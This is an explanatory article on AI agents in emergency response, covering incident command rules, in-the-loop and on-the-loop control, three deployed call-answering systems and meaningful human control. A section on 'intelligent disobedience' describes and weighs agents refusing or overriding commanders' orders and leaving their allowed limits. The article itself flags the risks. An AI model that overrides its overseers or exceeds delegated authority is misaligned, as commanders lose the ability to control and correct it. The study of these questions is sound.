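# AI agents as teammates in emergency response: human control at machine speed, resilience and accountability

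## Emergency command and AI agents: the background

Emergency response is the work that fire, ambulance, police and civil protection services do when an accident, a crime or a natural hazard threatens people or property. Computers have supported this work for decades. Dispatchers use computer-aided dispatch systems to log calls and track vehicles, and forecasters run storm and fire models before officials order an evacuation. More recently, developers have begun to build software that can carry out some response steps itself, such as questioning a caller, ranking incidents, proposing or sending an ambulance, or steering a drone. Developers call such software an AI agent, and some writers call it a teammate.

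An agent of this kind enters an organisation that already has strict rules about who may give orders to whom. Many of the hard questions about agents in emergencies concern how those rules apply to something that is not a person.

### From the call to the operations centre

In the United States, most emergencies are handled locally. A caller reaches a 911 centre, a call-taker finds out what has happened and where, and a dispatcher sends a crew. About 95 per cent of incidents stay small, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) course *IS-0200.c Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*. Such an incident needs a commander and a few "single resources", meaning individual people, crews or vehicles with their crews.

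The first responder to arrive takes command and does a "size-up", which means working out what has happened and how large the incident is, what hazards crews and the public face, who is hurt, what help is needed first, and where to put the command post. Life safety comes first, then stabilising the incident, then saving property, though crews often work on all three at once.

If the incident grows, the commander adds sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, but only as each is needed. The commander sets objectives and chooses a strategy, and the operations section, once it exists, chooses the tactics. In FEMA's example, a lorry has spilled hazardous material near a river. The objective is to keep the spill out of the water by six in the evening, the strategy is to use barriers, and the tactic is to build a dam of absorbent material between the crash and the creek.

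For a large incident, the city, county or state also opens an emergency operations centre away from the scene. There it gathers its departments, finds the resources the commander asks for, and handles matters that reach beyond the scene, such as shelters. The centre normally supports the commander and leaves responders at the scene to direct crews.

### The rules of the Incident Command System

The structure just described is the Incident Command System (ICS). StatPearls, an online medical reference work, traces it to a task force that reviewed the response to California wildfires in the 1970s. The reviewers found weak command hierarchies, conflicting radio codes and "freelancing", in which people went to the fire without being sent and without telling anybody. ICS was designed to fix these problems, and a presidential directive of 2003 made it part of a national system that agencies must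 follow to receive federal preparedness assistance. StatPearls also notes that evidence that ICS improves outcomes is still lacking. Its rules therefore show how responders have agreed to organise authority, which is not necessarily the best way to do it.

Five of those rules are relevant to AI agents. The *chain of command* is the line of authority from the commander down to the crews. Assignments, resource requests and progress reports must travel along it, while other information may pass in any direction. Under ICS, software may therefore send a wind forecast to everyone at a fire, but if it tells a crew where to go, it is acting as part of the chain of command.

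Under *unity of command*, each person reports to only one supervisor, so that nobody receives conflicting instructions. The rule holds even under a "unified command", in which several agencies jointly do the commander's job because none of them has the authority or the means to act alone. It is less clear how the rule would hold for one AI agent that serves the police, fire and ambulance services at once.

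*Manageable span of control* limits how many subordinates one supervisor has. FEMA's course, which is based on the 2017 edition of the national doctrine, gives the optimum as one supervisor to five subordinates. FEMA treats this ratio only as a guideline and notes that effective management often calls for a different one. An older range of three to seven still appears in one of the course's illustrations, and StatPearls still gives it as the rule. FEMA lists the type of incident, the nature of the task, the hazards, and the distances between people and resources as reasons to depart from the ratio. It does not list the speed at which subordinates act, presumably because human crews all work at roughly the same pace. A supervisor can follow five crews because each makes a limited number of decisions in an hour that matter to anyone else. A single piece of software could exceed that number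 in a minute and would still count as only one subordinate.

A fire chief at a building fire usually has the authority to command already, through the job. When an incident lies outside the commander's jurisdiction or exceeds the commander's existing powers, or when the law requires it, an elected official, chief executive or agency administrator grants the authority through a *delegation of authority*, ideally in writing. The document should cover legal and financial limits, reporting duties, the agency's priorities, and the conditions the commander must meet before handing over command or leaving. FEMA's sample is a short form on which the administrator names the commander and the incident, states to whom the commander is accountable, adds any special directions and names a stand-in for times when the administrator cannot be reached. The administrator and the commander then sign it. The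 official who grants the authority keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident.

The last of the five is *transfer of command*. In a long or increasingly complex incident, command may change hands several times. Each time, the incoming commander must receive a briefing on everything needed to continue safely, and all personnel must learn of the change, because they should always know who is in charge. A commander keeps delegated authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or a superior removes the commander for cause.

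### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other systems, not only produce text. People in the field use the term more loosely. Jessica Jensen, a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, says in the RAND podcast episode *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026) that even "artificial intelligence" has no agreed definition.

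Agents differ from two older kinds of tool. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) distinguish predictive models, which learn patterns from data and estimate an outcome or an unknown value, from generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. Suppose a 911 centre receives a call about smoke from a warehouse. A predictive model might return a 30 per cent chance that the fire will need a second wave of engines, and somebody would then have to decide what to do. A chatbot, which is a generative model with a text box, might answer a dispatcher's question about fires in stored batteries, but it would take no further action.

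An agent would receive a goal, such as getting an adequate first response to the address. It would read the transcript of the call, query the dispatch system for free engines, check for closed roads, select two engines and a ladder truck, and enter the order in the dispatch system. It would then wait for the crews to acknowledge, and select another engine if a crew did not.

A chatbot and an agent can use the same language model. Much of the difference is in what the operator allows the software to do to other systems. Without any change to its model, a chatbot that drafts evacuation messages becomes an agent, or part of one, when somebody connects it to the alerting system and lets it decide when to send them. Automation alone does not make software an AI agent. A fixed rule that sends the nearest ambulance to every cardiac arrest acts without a person but uses no AI model.

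In US government research, agents for emergency managers are still mostly a prospect. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Department of Homeland Security, describes how agents could combine data from separate agencies into one shared picture of an incident. Much of what it profiles is groundwork: protocols for exchanging requests between agents, a standard for connecting models to data and tools, and gateways for agent traffic.

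### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Whether an agent acts alone depends on where its operator has placed people in the decision process. For example, an agent might select an ambulance for a man with chest pain. The ambulance is the nearest one free, four minutes away, but it is also the last one covering the north of the city.

If a dispatcher is *in the loop*, the selection appears on the screen as a proposal, and the ambulance stays where it is until the dispatcher approves. If the dispatcher is *on the loop*, the order goes out at once, but the dispatcher is monitoring orders and can cancel it and turn the ambulance round. If people are *out of the loop*, the order goes out and nobody is in a position to stop it, though a supervisor may find it in the log the next morning.

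*Prior control* means the limits, rules and permissions that people set before the agent acts. Weeks before the call, the head of the dispatch centre and its medical director might have decided that the agent may send ambulances to chest pain by itself, but may never take the last ambulance out of a district without asking. If the call required the last ambulance, the agent would hold the order and pass it to the dispatcher, who would be in the loop for that decision and on the loop for those the agent may make by itself. Prior control can be combined with any position on the scale from in the loop to out of the loop, and where people are out of the loop, it is the only control they have before harm occurs.

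Practitioners do not always use the terms this strictly. In *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) use "human-in-the-loop" to mean that AI augments human judgment and public officials remain accountable for decisions based on its output. Their example is an experienced planner who checks a language model's assessment of an emergency plan. An official could meet that definition without approving each action in advance, so a promise to keep "a human in the loop" may mean much less than it appears to.

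Prior control resembles the written delegation of ICS because someone with authority sets out in advance what another may do, within which limits, and when to report back. But a commander who receives a delegation signs for it and can later explain how they used it, while an agent can do neither in any sense that would matter to an inquiry.

### How far emergency managers use AI now

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies that could support emergency management. About 53 per cent are for emergency response, 36 per cent for recovery and 12 per cent for preparedness. Nearly half of all the products are general tools with no documented use in emergencies. More than three quarters of the response products help with situational awareness (knowing what is happening and where) or with coordination and decision support.

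Few of these products seem to carry out the response themselves. In public warning, protective orders and evacuation, Jensen and colleagues found AI mostly in the early steps of detecting hazards, modelling their spread, drafting messages and planning routes. Humans or fixed rules still largely handled delivering the alert, issuing the order and moving people. The researchers also saw AI assistants beginning to appear in the software of emergency operations centres to summarise incoming reports, draft situation reports and answer questions. Their evidence comes almost entirely from public material, much of it the companies' own, and they could not observe which products agencies use or how well they work.

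The best figures on AI use are older and measure only access. The International Association of Emergency Managers produced *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) with Argonne National Laboratory and other partners, drawing on more than 1,700 emergency managers. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the study, 23 per cent of local offices and 58 per cent of state offices had access to AI of any kind, and only 11 per cent at either level had it in-house. Another 37 per cent of local offices said they could not obtain it, and 22 per cent did not know whether they had it. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only about 24 per cent of the local jurisdictions responded, compared with 73 per cent of the states.

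Jensen and colleagues cite a separate study by the consultancy Deloitte and the National Emergency Management Association, in which 79 per cent of state agencies wanted AI or machine learning that they did not yet use. *National Risk Study 2025* (Haseley, Roy Basu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a state official from the same project, who attributed the hesitation to a legislature that was still working out the rules.

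Practice has probably changed since then. On the RAND podcast in August 2026, Jensen said that adoption was at a very early stage in the 2025 data, but that anecdotal evidence now suggested a good deal of experimenting. Greenberg and Anderson heard similar reports in workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants most often mentioned language models, which they used for research, note-taking, translation and drafting incident action plans. Some used them through personal accounts because their employer had approved none, and some managers feared that less experienced staff would miss the models' errors. More sophisticated AI was not widespread. The closest thing to an agent that participants described was dispatch software that one city's public safety organisations were building to automate notifications, which a human would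 still approve.

Almost all of this evidence concerns emergency managers, who plan and coordinate. Little of it covers 911 centres, where software already answers some calls, or the drone programmes of police and fire departments. Decisions there are more frequent and more alike, so an agency has more to gain from letting an agent act. But the agent could issue orders faster than any supervisor can read them, and it could not formally accept responsibility for the authority it exercises. The agency would therefore need to settle how people control the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

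## What makes an AI agent a teammate

An emergency response agency has to decide what position an AI agent holds among the people it works with before settling who controls the agent and who answers for it. An agent has a *teammate role* if it shares a task with people, adjusts to them and takes direction from them. The term describes a position, so it doesn't imply that the agent has a mind or is equal in rank to people. Researchers have studied what software would need to do to fill this role since the 1980s, and they still disagree about whether anyone should call it a teammate.

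### People and machines as one system

In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods argued that engineers should treat a person and a machine working on the same problem as a single system. Their paper, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted 1999), contrasts this approach with earlier studies, which had looked at operators and machines mainly at the physical and physiological level. They called a system "cognitive" if it pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world, a definition that *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes. By that definition, a dispatcher and software that proposes which ambulance to send are both cognitive systems, and together they form a *joint cognitive system*. Its designer would judge it by how reliably the pair gets the right ambulance to the patient, so software that chose well but confused the dispatcher would be badly designed.

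Woods expected a person and a machine together to do better than either alone, because their knowledge only partly overlaps. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, found few measured examples of this. He cites a chemistry experiment in which people alone were correct about 66 per cent of the time, the machine alone about 72 per cent, and the two together about 76 per cent. This was a laboratory task, very different from emergency dispatch.

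In Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello, who work in business continuity and city emergency management, apply the idea to an imagined storm over a small suburb. A forecasting system predicts flash floods and alerts residents' phones, while a navigation app steers people around the water. Residents begin to leave before officials have issued any warning, so officials must check routes that people are already driving and bring their own message into line with the app's. They prefer a future in which emergency managers check the predictions, correct the evacuation plan with reports from the ground, and coordinate what the public hears. Kates and Martuscello do not say how long the checking would take. In a flash flood, a few minutes of earlier warning might be worth more than a consistent message, so the joint system would have to be fast as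 well as coordinated.

### What people need from a machine team member

A designer who accepts this view knows what to measure but still needs a list of what the machine must be able to do. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) derives four basic requirements from the way people coordinate.

The *Basic Compact* is an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to keep coordination from breaking down. It includes a duty to warn the other parties before dropping out. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a driver rushing someone to hospital might switch on the emergency blinkers to show other drivers that the car may no longer follow the usual rules. A dispatch agent would break the compact if it lost its feed of vehicle positions and kept recommending ambulances from an old list without telling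 anybody.

*Mutual predictability* means that each party can foresee roughly what the other will do, which both need in order to plan. But the more an agent adapts to its operator, the harder it becomes to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt in return.

*Directability* means that people can change what the agent does as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues favour doing this through policies, which are explicit bounds on the agent's behaviour that people can alter without rewriting its code. Such policies are a form of prior control, but a supervisor could still adjust them during an incident.

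*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and have to keep repairing. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the commander couldn't tell from the display.

Much of the rest of the list follows from these four requirements. An agent should show its status and intentions, recognise when a teammate is in trouble, take part in negotiating goals and help direct people's attention. In aviation, for example, when ice builds up on a wing, automation that doesn't show what it is doing can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing, until it nears its limit and the crew has to take over late and unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but a threshold that ignores context tends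 to trigger the alarm too early or too late. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already argued that people must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they see a need.

Klein and colleagues thought that agents might one day join a team in the way a young child or a novice can, taking things literally and with little sense of nuance. They wrote long before software could hold a fluent conversation, so their estimate of the technology is dated. Their requirements are much less so, because they describe what people need from anyone they work with.

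Other researchers set different requirements. According to McCarthy, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass wanted a teammate to share mental models with the others, put the group's needs before its own, see dependence on others as a good thing, and both give and receive trust. Almost no software would meet that standard. Some of their colleagues ask only that the software make decisions or act within its field, respond to new problems, and coordinate with others, which much ordinary modern software might do. The requirements of Klein and colleagues are more useful to an emergency service because staff can check most of them on the job.

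### Three systems that answer calls

In March 2026 the San Diego County Sheriff's Office began using an AI system called Hyper on its non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. According to Police1, a news site for police, Hyper asks callers what they need, then answers their question, texts them a link or transfers them to the right agency. If the call seems to involve an emergency, or if Hyper cannot tell how to help, it transfers the caller to the queue for a 911 operator. This makes Hyper an agent, though a modest one that does not answer 911 calls.

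Hyper answers up to 20 per cent of the non-emergency calls. The same operators staff the emergency and non-emergency lines, so each call that Hyper finishes gives them more time for emergencies. Captain Nathan Rowley, who commands the communications centre, said that waiting times on the non-emergency line had halved, though his office was still collecting data.

His staff spent six months preparing the system. They gave it tens of thousands of recorded calls, tried to confuse it, and sent the errors to the company for correction. Then they let it answer real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, while people watched and could step in. They left it on around the clock only after it had handled the 12 busiest hours of the day. This is a sensible way to make an agent predictable, at least to the people who take part.

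The rest of the staff knew less about Hyper, and Rowley admitted that his office could have explained it to them better. Deputies could not answer the public's questions about it, and some dispatchers worried that they needed the telephone assistant's permission to send a deputy. The staff lacked common ground about what the software was allowed to do, and better software would not have prevented this.

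In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI system nicknamed Lezle took close to 5,000 non-emergency calls in almost two months and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. Taylor reports these figures in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which draws on reporting by the local station K8 News. Many callers asked about records or warrants. But in the first days, the software mistakenly told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online. Terra Summers, a dispatcher there, said the county sends an officer to any car accident.

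From Summers's account, the system seems to have understood that the caller was reporting a crash but followed the wrong rule. A new dispatcher would learn the right one early, from colleagues if not from a manual. The mistake also casts some doubt on the headline figure, a 56 per cent reduction in call load. A crash victim sent to a web form would presumably count as a call handled without a dispatcher, so the figure measures work saved, not how many callers got the right answer. Taylor does not report how many crash callers the error affected.

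Lezle passes a call to a person as soon as it recognises certain words, such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire". This rule has the same weakness as the fixed alarm threshold in the cockpit. A caller who wants a copy of an old fire report could trigger the handover, while a dazed driver who says only that there has been an accident might not.

New Orleans is the only one of the three places where AI answers 911 calls, and it gives the AI the narrowest job. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the Orleans Parish Communication District explained the limits after a newspaper headline suggested that software would replace the city's call-takers. The tool, made by Carbyne, can start only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. It checks whether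 the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information about the incident, and if not, it routes the call to a person. The district's director, Karl Fasold, said the agency had used it for about two years.

These limits make the tool easy to predict, but some risks remain. It runs only when nobody is free, so a caller it routes to a person will presumably have to wait. Someone reporting a known crash may also have seen something the first caller missed, such as a passenger trapped in the back seat. Catching that new information matters more than recognising a duplicate report.

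None of these systems comes close to a full teammate role. Rowley accurately says, "We are not trying to make Hyper a dispatcher." The systems split calls with people more than they work on them together, and the two sides coordinate almost only at the handover. Neither Police1 nor Taylor mentions whether the dispatcher then receives the information the system has collected or the caller has to start again. People can direct the software, but mostly after the call. In Craighead County, dispatchers report errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer.

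### Agents planned for the command post

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a more ambitious system for the emergency operations centre. In this system, called Disaster Copilot, a central language model would coordinate specialised agents for flood warnings, damage assessment, supplies, evacuation and other tasks. Each agent would register what it can do, what data it needs and what it returns. When an official asked a question, the central model would break it into tasks, work out which had to come first, pass them to the right agents and combine the results. A shared memory would preserve earlier decisions for staff who arrive later.

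Li and colleagues imagine a Category 4 hurricane approaching Harris County, Texas. An emergency manager asks an AI system for the best evacuation plan, and it models several and recommends routes. It also works out where to store food and medical kits, and sends delivery notices to the logistics teams' phones. After landfall, it compares drone images of a bridge, marks the bridge impassable and recalculates the rescue teams' routes. Some of this is advice, but a delivery notice sent straight to a crew is closer to an assignment, which belongs in the chain of command.

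All of this is still a vision, which Li and colleagues propose reaching in three phases. At first the agents would only observe, while staff compared their forecasts with conventional ones and practised overruling them. Agencies would then build the agents' alerts into their procedures, so that a predicted flood level could trigger a decision on evacuation, and staff would mark false alarms for correction. In the last phase, operators who saw contradictory data would challenge the central model and settle the matter with the agents in a short negotiation, the kind of goal negotiation Klein and colleagues had asked for.

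The technology contractor Leidos is further along. It is working with the chip company NVIDIA to develop a group of agents called C2AI, short for command-and-control AI. SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike*, a repost of Leidos's own article, says that Leidos has built agents from NVIDIA's speech, language and vision models and is working towards operational use. The article gives no test results but describes a scenario in which a gas pipeline explodes. Agents transcribe the 911 calls, turn them into incident reports, listen to radio traffic and watch the city's cameras. When embers appear in a collapsed building, a planning agent adds a fire truck to the recommended response and asks the incident commander to "Affirm plan or provide input for revision". The commander expects the fire to grow and orders another engine and a ladder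 truck.

As described, C2AI meets the requirements of Klein and colleagues better than the telephone systems do. The commander can see what it proposes and change the plan while the incident is still developing. But the company wrote the scenario, in which the commander has time to think and the agents do not get in the way. The agents now in daily use have few of the qualities of a teammate, and the designs with more of them have not yet been proven in a real emergency.

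### The dispute over the word

In RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), social scientist Nelson Lim argues for treating AI as a teammate, which he believes makes it more likely to become one. He advises organisations to "onboard AI like a new hire" by starting it on less critical tasks, teaching staff where it tends to fail, and giving them a way to report problems. He says each system should also have one named human owner who is accountable for its performance and failures.

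San Diego followed much of this advice by testing Hyper at length and launching it in stages, though its captain insisted that Hyper was not a dispatcher. Evidently, an agency can introduce software as carefully as it would a recruit without calling it a colleague.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman asked designers to stop portraying machines as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and to speak instead of powerful tools and remotely operated devices. He says this doesn't require less automation. For example, a drone can hover or follow a route by itself while its operator still controls it.

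In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book, Shneiderman argues that talk of teammates obscures the fact that computers are neither legally nor morally responsible for anything. He says it also tempts designers to imitate people where a machine could do something better. His example is a rescue robot that sent its operators written descriptions of what it "saw", although a photograph would have given them more information faster. C2AI's camera agents also write descriptions, for example of a collapsed building with a large hole in its side. This may be more defensible when a city has hundreds of cameras and nobody can watch them all, but a commander would presumably still want the picture.

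Groom and Nass objected to the teammate label on the grounds of trust, and Shneiderman quotes their verdict that "robots fail as teammates". They reasoned that the label leads people to expect a human partner and to react badly when they do not get one. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, links the teammate metaphor to unclear responsibility and to people accepting or rejecting a machine's output too readily.

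Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that its critics attack a claim few people make. McCarthy distinguishes a machine that works with people on a shared problem from one that is as capable as a person, and finds that advocates of the tool metaphor often treat the two as the same. Their favourite examples, such as digital cameras and surgical robots, also involve simpler work than the teammate metaphor is meant for. He adds that people attribute minds and intentions to software with very little prompting, so designers should assume that users will see a teammate regardless of what the software is called.

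Some researchers model AI teammates on trained animals rather than human colleagues. A search dog does work that its handler cannot do, and nobody expects the dog to account for its actions at an inquiry. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), written for the military, draws on this relationship to argue that people should treat AI systems as teammates, but that the human handlers give the orders and bear responsibility for what the team does. It also recommends that handlers help with troubleshooting and repairs so that they learn why something went wrong. At Craighead County, mainly the administrators and the programmer would have that knowledge.

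The handler model resolves Shneiderman's worry about responsibility in principle, since a teammate need not be an equal. It is harder to say whether the word "teammate" misleads people in practice, because the dispute rests largely on argument and on studies of how people treat computers in general, with little evidence from emergency crews. In the San Diego episode, dispatchers misjudged the system's authority even though their captain never meant it to have any, which suggests that avoiding the word does not prevent misunderstanding. A written statement of what the software may do and whose orders it follows would have helped them more than the choice of label.

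### Should an agent refuse a dangerous order?

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should be able to refuse instructions, as good human teammates sometimes do. The argument starts with the example of a guide dog, which has learned to stay where it is if its blind handler tells it to go forward when a car is coming. Mirsky calls this *intelligent disobedience*, meaning that the agent departs from an instruction to serve the purpose behind it.

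She describes five steps that she developed with Peter Stone. Suppose an incident commander tells a dispatch agent to send a fire engine along a riverside road. The agent has a standing objective, such as keeping crews safe, and interprets the order's immediate objective as getting the engine to the fire. It infers the commander's plan for doing this and checks the plan against both objectives. If a sensor shows deep water on the road, the plan fails the check. The agent then has to mediate by suggesting another road, asking the commander to clarify or, if necessary, overriding the order.

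An agent that can only obey would send the engine into the water. But Mirsky's proposal requires that the agent and the people fully share objectives, that designers clearly define where the agent may act by itself, and that humans keep ultimate control over choices such as the threshold for stepping in. She would start with fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving to complex ones, such as law enforcement. She also warns that somebody could exploit an agent's capacity to disobey and turn it against its own safeguards.

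Emergency response meets these conditions poorly. A guide dog serves one handler, who almost never wants to walk in front of a car, but a commander may knowingly send a crew through water to reach children trapped on the other side. The agent would refuse because the order conflicts with crew safety, even though the commander had already weighed and accepted that risk. The agent might also be wrong about the danger, because its sensor is broken or the water has gone down.

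How far refusal conflicts with unity of command depends on what the agent does next. An agent that only reports the water breaks no rule. If it holds the order until the commander confirms it, the crew still takes instructions from one supervisor, but the engine leaves later. If it sends the engine by another road without asking, the crew may hear one route from the commander and another from the dispatch system. Mirsky's scale of disobedience extends to an agent that breaks the constraints on its own operation, such as a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. In an emergency service, that would mean exceeding the authority an official had delegated.

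The form of disobedience that best suits an emergency service is therefore an objection that the commander can overrule at once. But Mirsky notes that a refusal that goes against people's intuition can erode their trust even when it turns out well. Mistaken objections would presumably erode it faster, and a busy commander might soon start confirming orders without reading the warning.

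## What meaningful human control requires

A commander who confirms orders without reading the warnings still has the authority to refuse an order, but has little control. What is missing is usually called *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year, diplomats were debating it in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most agreed that people should control such weapons, but they did not agree on what would make that control meaningful.

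In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that applies well beyond weapons. On their account, people can have control without approving each action. Control depends on whether the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the right human reasons, and on whether somebody understands the system well enough to take responsibility for it.

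### Tracking and tracing

The account builds on a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In their theory, people are responsible for their actions only if they have *guidance control* over them. This requires that the mechanism behind the action, such as the person's deliberation, can recognise and respond to reasons for and against it, and that the person "owns" the mechanism. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, defines ownership as understanding the mechanism, supporting it, and accepting that others can hold one accountable for it. A paramedic who gives a drug out of habit has guidance control if she would stop on seeing an allergy bracelet and accepts the habit as her own.

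Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements to systems in which people and machines act together. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which van den Hoven co-wrote, restates the adapted requirements. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must properly understand, both technically and morally, how it behaves, what it can do and what effects it may have.

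In the technical sense used here, a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. Suppose a dispatch agent holds back an ambulance because it is the last one in the district. If a second ambulance arrives and the agent still holds back the first, it was not tracking the need for cover.

A system can meet either condition without the other. An agent trained on years of dispatch records might respond sensibly to every relevant reason even though nobody understands how. A flood siren that sounds on a fixed timetable is easy to understand but does not respond to flood conditions.

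### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system should follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew between proximal and distal reasons. A *proximal* reason is close to a single action, such as a driver's intention to brake now. A *distal* reason is broader and more remote, such as a plan to get home safely, a professional commitment or an institution's rule. A self-driving car can respond well to every proximal reason on the road and still fail to follow the driver's preference for a safe trip over a fast one.

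In an emergency service, these reasons belong to different people. A dispatcher wants an ambulance to reach a particular address as soon as possible. The medical director wants every district to keep some cover, and residents of an outlying village want help as dependable as the town gets. The software's designers might have tuned it for the shortest average response time because that figure helps sell it. An agent that always sent the nearest vehicle would follow the dispatcher's reasons closely but barely follow the director's.

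Baum and colleagues agree with the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that a system must track *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not they motivate anyone. The designers' commercial motive therefore does not count merely because it shaped the software. But if a reason holds for everyone, tracking it cannot show whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues answer that reasons attach to roles. For example, a member of an institution has reason to keep information confidential, and a supervisor has reason to mentor.

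That answer fits the Incident Command System, which already assigns objectives to the commander and tactics to the operations section. The public has no position in that chain of command, so an agent receives the public's reasons only if elected officials and administrators write them into the priorities they delegate, or if the agency asks residents directly.

### Four properties a designer can work on

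Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties to give engineers something more concrete than two philosophical conditions. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. The properties also apply fairly easily to emergencies.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already define the roads and conditions in which their automation can work, and a moral domain also defines what the system ought to do there. For example, a search drone over a flooded street can film every garden and window, but the fire service might allow this only while people are missing and forbid using the footage later to check for building violations.

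People and agents also need *appropriate and mutually compatible representations* of the task, of each other and of what each can do. A dispatch agent might count an ambulance as available once its crew has handed over the patient, while the dispatcher knows that the crew still has to clean the vehicle. The agent might then reasonably assign the ambulance to the next patient, who would have to wait while the crew cleaned it.

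Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask that a person's responsibility be *commensurate with their ability and authority* to control the system. For example, a night dispatcher might be able to cancel individual orders, while only the vendor can change the rule that keeps producing bad ones. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for the twentieth bad order unless the service had also given her the power to suspend the agent.

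Finally, the agent's actions should have *explicit links* to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. For example, a medical director who allows an agent to put callers with minor burns in a slower queue would sign that rule. The record of each such call would refer to the rule, whereas an ordinary log would show only that the software moved the caller.

One well-informed person anywhere in the chain can satisfy the tracing condition, even if that person is an engineer at the vendor whom nobody in the dispatch centre can reach at night. Requiring ability and authority corrects this weakness.

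### A fire door, an approval button and a search swarm

In many hospitals, magnets hold the fire doors open and release them when the alarm detects smoke. Nobody approves the closing, and often nobody sees it. Yet the doors respond to the smoke, and they close without locking because their designers considered both the need to hold back smoke and the need to let people through. The designers and the fire inspector understand how the doors work. The doors arguably meet both conditions for meaningful human control with nobody in the loop, though they cannot respond to a reason that their designers did not foresee.

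Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, set a stricter standard, under which people make all moral decisions. The door meets even this standard, which allows a machine to carry out a decision that people have made in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is unclear. A guided torpedo only executes its operators' decision, but a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain kind of ship has more room to interpret its instructions. A dispatch agent told to put "serious" calls first would have even more.

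Suppose a dispatcher must press a button to approve each of an agent's orders, and a new order appears every few seconds. She is in the loop, but if she would approve a bad order just as quickly, her approval does not make the outcome respond to any reason. The agent's rules may still track the right reasons, but then the people who wrote the rules have the control, and her approval adds little except that she can be blamed for the outcome. Longo, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. The button gives the dispatcher that power, but she has almost no time to acquire the knowledge.

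The hardest of the three cases is a drone swarm that searches a collapsed neighbourhood at night and goes first to the strongest heat signatures. Its operator is attentive, has a clear map and can redirect any drone. But people who are under rubble or a wet blanket, or whose bodies have cooled, give off a weak signal and may need help soonest. The swarm would track the operator's proximal reason, to find people quickly, but not the rescue service's distal reason, to help those in greatest need. The operator could not easily correct this, because a map of detected people does not show where the sensors would have missed someone.

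Longo warns that in such a system, eligibility for rescue may come to depend on being visible to the sensors. The swarm is hypothetical, but existing sensors do have uneven blind spots. In one study Longo cites, drones estimated people's heart rates with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed in a third of the recordings. Motion, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. He therefore wants evaluators to measure missed detections, unusable readings and reversed priorities as well as average accuracy.

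With two hours of battery left, a commander who knew about the blind spots might reasonably choose to favour strong signals because doing so finds the most people per flight. The choice would then trace back to someone who understood it, and the commander could send a ground crew to the streets where the drones sense poorly. The same software could therefore be under meaningful control in one fire service and not in another, depending on what the people in charge know about its limits and do about them.

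### Experiments with soldiers and firefighting robots

Van Diggelen and colleagues tested an early design with eight soldiers. Each walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had hit a block of flats, and worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots on search and rescue. Some of the soldiers said meaningful human control mattered to them, but not if it meant more work, such as approving many of the robot's activities. They also said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing.

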